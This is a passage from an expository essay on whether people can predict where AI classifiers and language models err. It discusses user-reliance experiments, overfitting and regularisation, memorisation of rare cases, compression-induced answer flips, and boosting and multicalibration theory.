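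That reversal is small, and it depends on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not on people's choices about when to use each model. The respondents also saw only one answer before they updated, whereas regular users see hundreds. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models are much more capable, but the problem would remain if their remaining errors fell where people did not expect them.

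In at least one experiment, experience only partly corrected people's assumptions about AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 paper, examined what people believe about their own abilities, other people's and those of AI agents. Participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, so that an agent good at one thing would be good at the rest. They still expected this after seeing evidence against it, and they did not fully learn the agents' separate strengths and weaknesses. This makes an error boundary harder to learn, because someone who judges an AI as generally good or generally bad will miss the differences between the groups of cases she needs to tell apart.

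### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People may assume that the things they find difficult are also difficult for an AI. Raux (2023) registered an experiment, *Human learning about AI performance*, to test this with mathematics questions from standardised tests. Online participants earned money for solving the questions and for predicting whether another person, or ChatGPT, would get them right. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge an AI by human standards of difficulty, so their opinion of it falls more when it fails an easy question than when it fails a hard one.

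In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors also make people less willing to use a tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times. For half the participants, it failed on the simplest diagrams, and for the other half, on the most complex.

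Each participant then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on them. If her bid was at least as high as a price drawn at random, she paid that price, wrote a description and received 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. Under these rules, the best bid is what the chance is worth to the bidder. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90 percent of the time and did not mind risk should have bid about 45 cents.

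Participants bid less the more errors they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids based only on the success rates they had just watched would have averaged about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid less than this because they disliked the risk or doubted that they could describe the diagrams properly. Their bids also fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, rather than the roughly 20 cents expected from the success rates alone.

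Which diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference to participants' bids. Those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later, exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones. Seeing errors on easy diagrams rather than hard ones also lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them.

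This does not show that participants ignored the pattern. After five errors on the simplest diagrams, a participant who had learned the boundary perfectly would bid high on complex diagrams and nothing on simple ones. If the errors had been on the complex diagrams, she would do the reverse. The new diagrams were a balanced mix, so her average bid would be about the same in both cases, and about the same as if she had noticed only that half of the attempts failed. To find out what participants had learned, one would need to compare each person's bids on simple diagrams with their bids on complex ones.

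Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a tool may depend on how clearly they can see its limits, not on whether those limits resemble human ones. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. In this experiment, both patterns were easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. The researchers propose a further study in which the errors would be random or would depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, and they expect people to rely on the tool less. This study would be close to a test of Marvin's stochastic boundaries with a generative tool. *Navigating AI Errors*, a 2026 conference paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

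### Errors in one task and reliance in another

People who know which task an AI fails at may still let those failures affect how they use it for other tasks. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to play a farmer who predicts how much extra water two invented crops need. Participants received a simple rule that made accurate predictions easy for one crop, but they had to work out a rule for the other from limited experience, and they did worse on it. They could make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI system.

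The system either made the best possible predictions for both crops or erred systematically on one of them. Because the two tasks were unrelated, its errors on one crop were no evidence of its accuracy on the other, and participants should have decided separately whether to use it for each. But when the system erred on the hard crop, participants used it less for the easy crop, where its predictions were still the best possible. When it erred on the easy crop, they tended to use it more for the hard one.

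The second result is odd if people form a single general opinion of an AI's quality, because an error should then reduce their trust everywhere. Perhaps participants saw the system as a specialist and divided the work accordingly. Whether or not they did, they could tell which crop the errors were on, yet the errors still changed how they used the system for the other crop.

Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell when such behaviour is a mistake. A doctor who sees a classifier misjudge rare diseases may have reason to doubt it on common ones, if it uses the same laboratory data for both. Her doubt would be a mistake only if she had good evidence that the errors were unrelated.

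Erlei and colleagues also varied the size of the random errors. They found moderate evidence that people used the system more for the hard crop when the system's errors were frequent but small than when they were rare but large. They link this to people having less confidence in their own predictions when perfect predictions are almost impossible. A classifier's error boundary doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, because it treats each output only as right or wrong.

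### Telling people where the errors are

A developer could describe an error boundary to users instead of waiting for them to discover it. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues built a system that groups the questions a model tends to get wrong, describes each group in words and teaches the descriptions to users. This made people more accurate when they worked with an image-recognition model, but not with a language model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason.

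They first checked whether there was any pattern to teach. For each group of questions, they calculated the coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the questions in the group wrong.

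The researchers sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one requires, and set aside one skill on which accuracy was zero so that it would not distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together contained 37.6 percent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, with 11.2 percent. A user who learned to avoid GPT-4o for that skill would still meet almost nine in ten of its errors elsewhere. In Marvin's terms, these are two-sided boundaries, the kind that players failed to learn. A better grouping might capture more of the errors.

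Stringham and colleagues then tested whether a program could find these groups without the skill labels. They scored each automatic description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched a known group. Simply showing GPT-4o all the model's wrong answers and asking what they had in common produced scores close to 4 in several cases. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used never scored above 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. People taught with that method may have learned little because the lessons were vague.

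The earlier study may also have measured the wrong thing. It counted how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. In Marvin's game, a player who knows that the advice is wrong can press a button to get the right answer, so her score reflects what she knows about the errors. But someone who knows that a language model is bad at statistics may be no better at it herself, in which case her knowledge doesn't improve her score. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people whether they would use the model for each question.

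Researchers have no agreed way to measure what people know about a system. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 review of 88 studies, found that researchers define mental models in different ways and use a wide range of methods. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes a common distinction between functional mental models, which concern how to use a system, and structural ones, which concern how it works. A doctor can have a good structural model of a classifier and still not know where it fails, so a study that tests whether people know how a system works may miss the knowledge they need to decide whether to accept its advice.

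With the new measure, teaching seemed to help. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged the same questions before and after reading descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. Those without graduate training in computer science improved the most. But no comparison group judged the questions twice without reading the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

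The lessons also made people's judgements less accurate in some subjects. The share of correct judgements fell from 64 to 12 percent on questions about moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning, though it rose from 13 to 87 percent on global facts. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them.

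## Errors that come from simplifying in order to generalise

Lessons about a classifier's errors can help only if the errors have a pattern. Bansal and colleagues suggest that errors may be scattered because learning algorithms misclassify some cases near the decision boundary in order to produce a simpler model, such as a lower-degree polynomial. The simpler model generalises, meaning it does well on new cases. None of the Marvin experiments tests this suggestion, because the researchers chose Marvin's errors themselves.

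### Why an algorithm gives up training cases

Suppose a typist has entered 5 percent of the labels wrongly in a training set of patients. A simple algorithm gives each new patient the label of the most similar patient in the training set. It reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, because each training patient is most similar to himself. But about 5 percent of new patients will most closely match a patient with a wrong label, and the algorithm will mislabel them. It has overfitted, meaning it has learnt accidents of the training set that do not hold for new cases.

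Another version takes a majority vote among the three most similar training patients. If all three truly belong to the new patient's class, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of their labels are wrong. The probability of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent.

The voting version no longer reproduces most of the typist's mistakes, because two correctly labelled neighbours usually outvote each one. Its output differs from the recorded label in about 5 percent of training cases, but it makes about a seventh as many errors on new ones. But voting can also override genuine exceptions. If a patient has a rare disease and his two closest neighbours do not, they outvote his label even though it is correct.

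Many algorithms limit complexity more directly, through regularisation. They choose the model with the lowest value of

training error + λ × complexity,

where complexity might be the number of bends in a curve or the size of a network's weights, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose a straight line misclassifies 2 of 20 training cases and a curve with four bends misclassifies none. If each bend costs 0.05, the line scores 0.10 and the curve 0.20, so the algorithm chooses the line. If each bend costs 0.01, the curve wins with 0.04. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives the standard reasoning. Fitting each mislabelled case or outlier takes extra complexity, so with the right balance an algorithm can find the patterns without the accidents.

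### Approximation error and estimation error

Too strong a penalty causes errors of its own. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, split a classifier's error rate on new cases into three parts. Let R(h) be the error rate of the trained classifier h, R_H the lowest error rate in the set H of models that the algorithm can choose from, and R* the Bayes error. Then

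R(h) = [R(h) − R_H] + [R_H − R*] + R*.

The estimation error, R(h) − R_H, arises when the algorithm does not find the best model in its set, often because it has too little data. The approximation error, R_H − R*, arises when even the best model in the set is too simple or has the wrong shape. The Bayes error, R*, comes from noise in the outcome, and no choice of model can remove it.

Enlarging the set of models an algorithm can choose from can lower the approximation error and cannot raise it. But it gives the algorithm more ways to fit accidental patterns in the data, so with the same amount of data the estimation error usually rises. Simplifying in order to generalise means accepting some approximation error to avoid a larger estimation error.

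### A straight line and a wavy boundary

A small example shows what approximation error looks like to different observers. Inputs are points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, where x1 is the distance across and x2 the distance up. The true boundary is the wave

x2 = 0.5 + 0.1 sin(10πx1),

which completes five cycles across the square. The model uses the horizontal line x2 = 0.5 instead. It is wrong about the points between the line and the wave, which form ten thin patches, alternately above and below the line. Their total area is 0.1 × 2/π, so the model errs on about 6.4 percent of inputs.

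The wave fully determines the class, and no other horizontal line has a lower error rate. If the algorithm can choose only horizontal lines, all of the 6.4 percent is therefore approximation error. If a small sample had led it to choose the line x2 = 0.55, the error rate would be about 7.2 percent, and the additional 0.8 points would be estimation error.

With only 20 training cases, an algorithm might do well to choose a straight line. On average, one or two cases would contradict it, and they would look much like typing mistakes. With 1,000 cases, about 64 would contradict the line. These would form ten recognisable groups, so a more flexible algorithm could follow the wave.

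Someone who knows both coordinates and the true curve can identify every error the line makes, so for them the error boundary is deterministic. Someone who knows only whether a case lies within 0.1 of the line can rule out errors outside that band, which is 80 percent of the square. Inside the band, the model is wrong about 32 percent of the time, and this person cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. In the notation for Marvin's boundaries, the formula "within 0.1 of the line" gives (0, 0.32), which is stochastic but one-sided.

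He would do slightly better if he knew the exact distance d from the line. The share of errors at that distance is

1/2 − arcsin(10d)/π,

which is about one half next to the line, one third at a distance of 0.05, and zero at 0.1. He could use this to check the closest cases first. But because the share never rises above one half, his best guess about any single case would still be that the model is right.

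### Simple models with predictable errors

In the wave example, simplification leaves scattered errors for an observer who sees too little, but other simplifications leave errors that are easy to predict. For example, a program that calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by four ignores the exception for years such as 1800 and 1900, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400. This rule would be a good choice for an algorithm trained on the years 1901 to 2099, because the exception never occurs in that period. The program makes exactly three errors in every 400 years, and anyone who knows the calendar can list them.

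The readmission classifier that has learnt only the age rule is similar, because it leaves out one group that is easy to describe. Its errors on younger patients also show that a simple model can misclassify cases far from its decision boundary.

A more complex model can have more scattered errors than a simple one. The algorithm that copies the closest training label makes its mistakes near the typist's slips, so a doctor who has never seen the training records would find an error rate of about 5 percent in every group of patients, as with classifier B. Voting reduces this rate to 0.7 percent, but the remaining errors are just as hard to tell apart from the right answers.

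You can't tell much about a model's error boundary from how simple the model is, because the errors depend on the difference between the model and the truth. The straight line is about as simple as a model can be, but its error region has ten separate patches because the truth is wavy. The claim that simplification makes errors stochastic therefore holds when the observer can't see, or can't work out, what the model leaves out, but not when the observer can describe it.

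### Networks that fit every training case

The claim also assumes that algorithms get some training cases wrong in order to generalise, but large neural networks often don't. Feldman notes that they typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training cases right, even when their accuracy on new cases is only 50 to 80 percent. They can reach over 90 percent training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even after researchers replace all its labels with random ones. Regularisation strong enough to make them ignore mislabelled cases would have prevented this.

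If a network gets nearly all its training cases right but a third of new cases wrong, training cases sacrificed for simplicity cannot account for most of its errors. The network may still be simplifying, because infinitely many functions fit the same training cases and training has to settle on one of them. In the dissertation *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) asks why networks with more adjustable numbers than they need, and no explicit penalty for complexity, still do well on new cases. One part covers how the training procedure itself limits a network's effective complexity.

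In the wave example, a network could fit 1,000 training cases exactly and still have a boundary that is straighter than the true curve between them. Its errors would lie in thin slivers along the wave, and their positions would depend on where the training cases fell. Someone who knew the network's exact boundary and the true curve could identify every error. But an observer without the training cases or the network would find these slivers harder to predict than the ten regular patches of error the straight line leaves.

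### Remembering rare cases

Feldman argues that fitting every training case can be the best way to generalise when the data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of case together make up a large share of the total. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species from many angles and in many settings, and some combinations appear only once in a training set.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures. A kind of bird that makes up 1 in 50,000 of all pictures will appear in it about once. If the algorithm memorises that picture's label, it can recognise the same kind later, which lowers its error rate by up to 1 in 50,000. A freak picture, of a kind that makes up 1 in 10 million, may also appear once, but memorising its label is almost useless. The algorithm can't distinguish the two cases from a single picture of each, so it has to memorise both to avoid missing the useful one.

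Feldman calculates how much the error rate rises when an algorithm does not fit single examples of a kind. The calculation uses a population of 50,000 kinds, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 cases, about 17 percent are the only example of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best possible algorithm has an error rate of about 15 percent, and one that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. This assumes that the algorithm can't work out a rare kind's label from the other cases. Fitting single examples is less useful when their labels are often wrong, and it can make the model worse, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

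Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real networks. They measured how far a network had memorised a training case by the difference

P(right on the case, trained with it) − P(right on the case, trained without it).

Researchers trained 2,000 networks on random 70 percent samples of ImageNet, because retraining once for every picture would have taken millions of runs. For each picture, they compared the accuracy of the networks that had trained on it with the accuracy of those that had not. A difference near 1 means that a network gets the picture right only if it has seen it in training.

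About 32 percent of the training pictures had a difference of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The most memorised pictures were a mix of unusual examples and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test pictures, about 2.6 percent of the test set, for which including one particular training picture raised the estimated chance of a right answer by at least 15 percentage points. In most of these pairs, the two pictures looked obviously alike. A user who sees only the test picture cannot know whether its near twin was in the training set, so some of these errors will seem random to her. Someone who could search the training set could better predict them.

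An algorithm that simplifies more tends to misclassify these rare cases first. Feldman uses this to explain why regularisation and compression can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. A doctor who can recognise the small group then knows that the error rate is high for that group, though not necessarily which members the classifier will get wrong.

### Compressed models with the same accuracy

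Developers can see how simplification changes a model's answers by compressing a trained model and comparing its answers on the same cases before and after. They compress models to save memory and time, not to make them generalise better. Quantisation rounds a network's weights to fewer binary digits, and pruning removes individual weights or whole layers.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six ways of quantising language models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, which they call flips. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate is the share of answers that go from right to wrong plus the share that go from wrong to right, while the change in accuracy is the difference between those shares. If a model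 loses 6 right answers in 100 and gains 6 others, its accuracy stays the same but its flip rate is 12 percent.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if a model is 60 percent accurate both before and after compression, the share of questions both versions answer correctly can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, report a measurement that lies between these extremes. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to 8 bits and to 6 bits, and gave both copies 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy scored 49.5 percent and the 6-bit copy 49.8 percent, but they gave different answers to 15.8 percent of the questions. In some of these cases both answers were wrong, so the 6-bit copy failed at most about 8 percent of the questions that the 8-bit copy had got right,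 and corrected at most about the same number. A user who knew exactly which questions the 8-bit copy got wrong could be mistaken about as many as one in six questions for the 6-bit copy, and could not detect this from its accuracy.

Larger models usually change less when compressed. Dutta and colleagues found flip rates of 3 to 8 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 after 4-bit quantisation. Khan and Tiwari (2026) found in *Sirius-Tiamat* that the type of question matters too. They compressed a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between named options and counted how many of its decisions changed, both on data like its training data and on public test questions of unfamiliar kinds.

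| Change to the model | Decisions changed, familiar data | Decisions changed, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits (bf16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Deleting six layers | 0.9% | 9.1% |

A developer who checked only familiar data would have badly underestimated the changes on unfamiliar data. The difference may be unusually large here, because the original model did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar questions, so few of its answers there were stable to begin with. The familiar data were also synthetic and labelled by language models.

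### Which answers change

Answers change mostly where the original model was unsure, which fits the idea that simplification affects cases near the decision boundary. The margin is the gap between the model's probabilities for its two most likely options. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. The higher rate for wrong answers helps to explain why gains and losses nearly cancel, since with four options a changed wrong answer has a fair chance of becoming right.

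*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Each time a model chose the next word or part of a word, Felicio compared its probabilities with those of the altered copy. The share of choices that changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, if compression shifted an average of 3 percent of the probability from some words to others, about 3 percent of the choices changed.

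A choice can change only if compression shrinks its margin, and compression shrank small margins about as often as it widened them. Someone who sees the margins therefore knows which choices are at risk, but not which ones compression will change. They are in much the same position as the person in the wave example who knows only the distance from the straight line.

Margins can still rank decisions by how likely rounding is to change them. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, the original model's margin separated the decisions that 4-bit rounding changed from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.91. But a changed answer may be an improvement, so the margin predicts changes rather than errors.

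Khan and T tested whether the changes could also predict errors. Ranking questions by how much a lower-precision copy disagreed with the 8-bit copy's answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.684. Ranking them only by how evenly the 8-bit copy spread its probability among the options did almost as well, at 0.682. Disagreement between the copies therefore added little to what could be predicted from the model's own uncertainty. Random noise in the weights was about as informative as rounding. Running the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, with an AUC of 0.732.

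Some forms of compression also distort a model's confidence scores. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers, fewer than 1 percent of decisions on familiar data changed, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 39.2 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 3.6 points. Without this correction, a doctor who used the scores to decide when to trust the model would have misjudged its reliability.

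### Rare and common cases under compression

If compression removes rare knowledge first, as Feldman's theory suggests, the lost answers should fall in groups that an observer could learn to recognise. Evidence from medical images supports this. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that identify conditions in chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no finding but only 88 with pneumomediastinum, air in the central part of the chest.

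Performance on rarer conditions generally fell earlier, and by more, with all four pruning methods, and much of this decline did not show in the average score. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common condition but only a few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something the network needs to recognise the rare condition. They did not test this explanation directly, and some conditions did not follow the trend.

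The pruning method can also cause uneven damage that has little to do with lost capacity. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies small networks that detect intrusions into internet-connected devices. Most of the uneven damage in these networks came from pruning them layer by layer, and a better method could avoid it. The smaller remainder did seem to come from lost capacity.

Language models' knowledge of facts shows a different pattern. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models and asked them about famous and obscure subjects. Mild compression preserved similar shares of both kinds of knowledge. Under stronger compression, the models often lost a larger share of their knowledge of famous subjects than of obscure ones. For example, if accuracy fell from 50 to 25 percent on famous subjects and from 20 to 12 percent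 on obscure ones, the model would have kept half of what it knew about famous subjects and three fifths of what it knew about obscure ones.

Unless compression had ruined them altogether, the models still answered questions about famous subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones. A user who trusted a compressed model less on obscure subjects would therefore be right about where its error rate was highest, but she could miss many of the new errors, because compression had added them on subjects where the original model was reliable. The model's confidence might not alert her either, since Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often remained fairly confident on questions that the original had answered correctly and they now got wrong.

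## Whether training removes the errors that could be predicted

Anyone who knows the leap-year rule can list the errors of a program that calls every fourth year a leap year. A developer who knew the rule would remove those errors by adding the missing exception. Similarly, a classifier's remaining errors might be hard to predict because training has already corrected the predictable ones.

### The argument for two classes

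Suppose a simple rule picks out a region that holds 5 percent of all inputs, and the classifier is wrong about 70 percent of them. With two classes, reversing an answer turns a wrong one into a right one and a right one into a wrong one. Reversing every answer in the region therefore cuts its error rate from 70 to 30 percent, and the overall error rate falls by

0.05 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 2 percentage points.

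Suppose a region contains a share m of the inputs, and the classifier's error rate there is p. Reversing its answers in that region raises accuracy by m(2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is above one half. A learning algorithm that aims for the lowest error rate would already have made this correction if it could express and find it. So after training, no rule that the algorithm could express and find picks out a region where the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

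An observer limited to the same rules can then do no better than guess that the classifier is right every time. Her guesses are wrong exactly as often as the classifier is, which is the worst result possible at that error rate.

The argument depends on which rules are within the algorithm's reach. Theorists have made this precise in work on boosting, multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

### Boosting

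Boosting combines many rough rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate classifier. In *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1999) compare it to a gambler who consults an expert on horse racing. The expert can't state a complete strategy, but when shown a particular set of races, he can offer a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has won most often lately. The gambler shows him one set of races after another and combines the rules he gives.

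Their algorithm, AdaBoost, first gives all training cases equal weight and runs a simple learning algorithm to get a rule. It then raises the weight of the cases the rule got wrong. If the rule is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, each of those 20 then counts four times as much as each of the other 80, so the errors and the right answers have the same total weight. On the reweighted cases the old rule is no better than a coin toss, so the next rule has to capture something the old one missed. The final classifier is a vote among all the rules, with more accurate rules counting for more.

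If every rule has a weighted error rate of at most 1/2 − γ, the share of training cases that the vote gets wrong after T rounds is at most

(1 − 4γ²)^(T/2).

For rules that are wrong 40 percent of the time, γ is 0.1, and the bound drops below 1 in 1,000 after 339 rounds, so a training set of 1,000 cases has no errors left. If errors remain after 339 rounds, the simple algorithm must have failed in at least one round to find a rule that was wrong no more than 40 percent of the time.

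This guarantee covers only the training cases. Freund and Schapire report that boosting sometimes overfits but often does not, and that its error rate on new cases sometimes keeps falling even after its training error reaches zero. Boosting can fail if the data are scarce or if the rules are too weak or too complex. It also seems especially sensitive to noise, perhaps because it treats a case with a mistyped label as a hard case and gives it more weight each round.

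### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is a condition on a model's predictions across a whole population. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives for a case x, and let y be the true label, 0 or 1. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) take a class C of test functions c, with values between −1 and 1, and call the model multiaccurate if

E[c(x)(f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C,

where E is the average over the population. Suppose c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and C contains both c and −c. The condition then requires the model's average prediction for the group to be close to the share of the group whose label is 1. Small groups get less protection. With α = 0.01, the average can be off by 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, because 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01.

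A correct average doesn't guarantee few errors. If half of a group returns to hospital and the model gives every member a 50 percent probability of returning, it meets the condition for that group, but its predictions don't help identify who will return. Kim and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy implies a low error rate in a sizeable group if C contains a function that nearly reproduces the group's true labels.

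One method makes a classifier multiaccurate by training an auditor, a simple model that predicts the gap between the classifier's outputs and the true labels on a small set of new cases. If the auditor finds a pattern, the method adjusts the predictions to remove it and repeats the audit until the auditor finds no pattern larger than a threshold α.

They tried this on a network they had trained on more than 200,000 photographs to classify faces as male or female. It was 98.4 percent accurate on test pictures from the same collection. On a second collection, more evenly balanced by gender and skin colour, it misclassified 39.8 percent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. An audit with 855 labelled pictures cut the error rate for darker-skinned women to 12.5 percent and the overall rate from 9.9 to 3.9 percent, although the rate for darker-skinned men rose from 1.0 to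 2.9 percent. The auditor had no labels for skin colour. The test set contained only 415 people, so the figures for single groups are rough.

Reversing every answer for the darker-skinned women would have raised their error rate to 60.2 percent. The audit succeeded because it used a compact numerical summary of each picture to make finer distinctions among these women. A group with an error rate below one half may therefore still contain errors that a learner could correct.

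### Multicalibration

Suppose a lender gives everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying a loan. His predictions are calibrated for the neighbourhood as a whole, but they unfairly understate the chances of residents who are very likely to repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses a case like this to motivate multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated inside every group in a large collection. Among the members of a group who receive a probability v, the share with the outcome must be within α of v. If the collection includes residents with steady jobs, and most of them repay, the lender can no longer give them the neighbourhood average.

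The groups can overlap, and the collection can contain every group that a limited kind of rule can define, such as rules that combine four attributes. It can't contain every possible group, because one possible group is exactly the people who turned out to repay, and no model could learn to identify them from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that an efficient rule could have identified from the data. The same kind of restriction stops a list of past errors from counting as a rule.

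Perfect multicalibration rules out the regions in the two-class argument. Suppose the classifier answers "no" when the predicted probability is below one half and "yes" otherwise. Among patients in a group who receive a predicted probability of 30 percent, 30 percent have the outcome, so 30 percent of the answers are wrong. The same reasoning applies at every other probability, so the error rate in the group can't exceed one half. Once an observer knows a patient's predicted probability, learning that the patient belongs to the group doesn't change the estimated risk of error.

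Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can correct any model in this way without making its probabilities less accurate overall, and that the corrected model only needs to be slightly larger. Finding the groups is the hard part. Learning a multicalibrated model is as hard as finding a rule in the class that beats guessing whenever one exists. For some classes, there may be no efficient way to find such a rule, so errors that follow it can survive.

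### What ordinary training achieves

Most developers don't run these corrections and only train a model to minimise a loss. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that this can be enough to prevent large calibration failures that a small network could detect. Suppose a network of k units can detect a calibration failure of size γ in a larger network of n units. Joining the two gives a network of roughly n + k units whose average squared loss is lower by at least γ². But the lowest loss that a network can reach lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop by a large amount only a few times. Therefore, for any α > 0 and for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size has no failure larger than √α that a k-unit network could detect.

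For the region with 5 percent of inputs and a 70 percent error rate, the size of the failure is at least 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.01, because a two-class model's predicted error rate never exceeds 50 percent. To exclude a failure of this size, α must be just under 0.0001. If ten units can pick out the region, about 120,000 network sizes could still leave it uncorrected, or about 1.2 percent of all sizes up to ten million.

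The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss on the whole population. It doesn't cover limited training sets or the algorithms developers use in practice. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness requires no extra work. The theorem also requires a flexible class of models, because the logistic regression with the lowest loss may not be calibrated even on the population as a whole.

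*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) finds in experiments that some ordinary models of tabular data already have little multicalibration error, but that further correction generally reduces it. In the experiments in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), models trained on weak labels (incomplete or indirect ones) were less calibrated.

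*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, of a correction that runs on hundreds of Meta's models. The correction trains decision trees to adjust a model's predictions, using the input features and the predictions themselves. Each round starts from the previous round's adjusted predictions, and training stops when a round doesn't improve results on held-out cases. The correction improved log loss, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are, for 88.7 percent of more than 120 models. In live comparisons, it did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, which recalibrates the scores without using the features.

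If training had removed every pattern that decision trees could find, the features would have given MCGrad no advantage over Platt scaling. These models therefore had errors that someone could have predicted and corrected. But log loss can improve without changing any yes-or-no answers, and the share of models that improved doesn't measure how much each one gained.

### Where the argument fails

Even if training removes every region where the classifier is mostly wrong, it can leave large differences in risk between regions. The doctor's classifier errs on 18 percent of one half of her patients and 2 percent of the other. Reversing its answers would not help in either half, but she can still catch most of its errors by checking the riskier half. In the Marvin game, overriding is worthwhile once the error rate passes 20 percent, well below the 50 percent above which reversing the answers would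 help.

An algorithm may also leave a region uncorrected because it is designed to minimise something other than the error rate. The readmission model of Bayati and colleagues recommends a follow-up programme for any patient whose chance of readmission is above about 27 percent. Among patients with a 30 percent chance, 70 percent would have stayed home without the programme. Reversing the recommendations for these patients would reduce the number of wrong predictions, but on the study's figures it would cost the hospital about 136 dollars per patient.

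When training data is scarce, an algorithm can miss a region of errors that it could otherwise correct. In a training set of 100 cases, a region with 5 percent of the inputs contains about five cases, of which perhaps four are errors. Four or more errors would occur 19 percent of the time even if the true error rate were one half, so they are weak evidence that reversing the answers would help. With 1,000 cases, 35 errors out of 50 would be much stronger evidence, because 35 or more would occur only about 0.3 percent of the time at that error rate. But an algorithm that searches thousands of regions will still find several with this many errors by chance.

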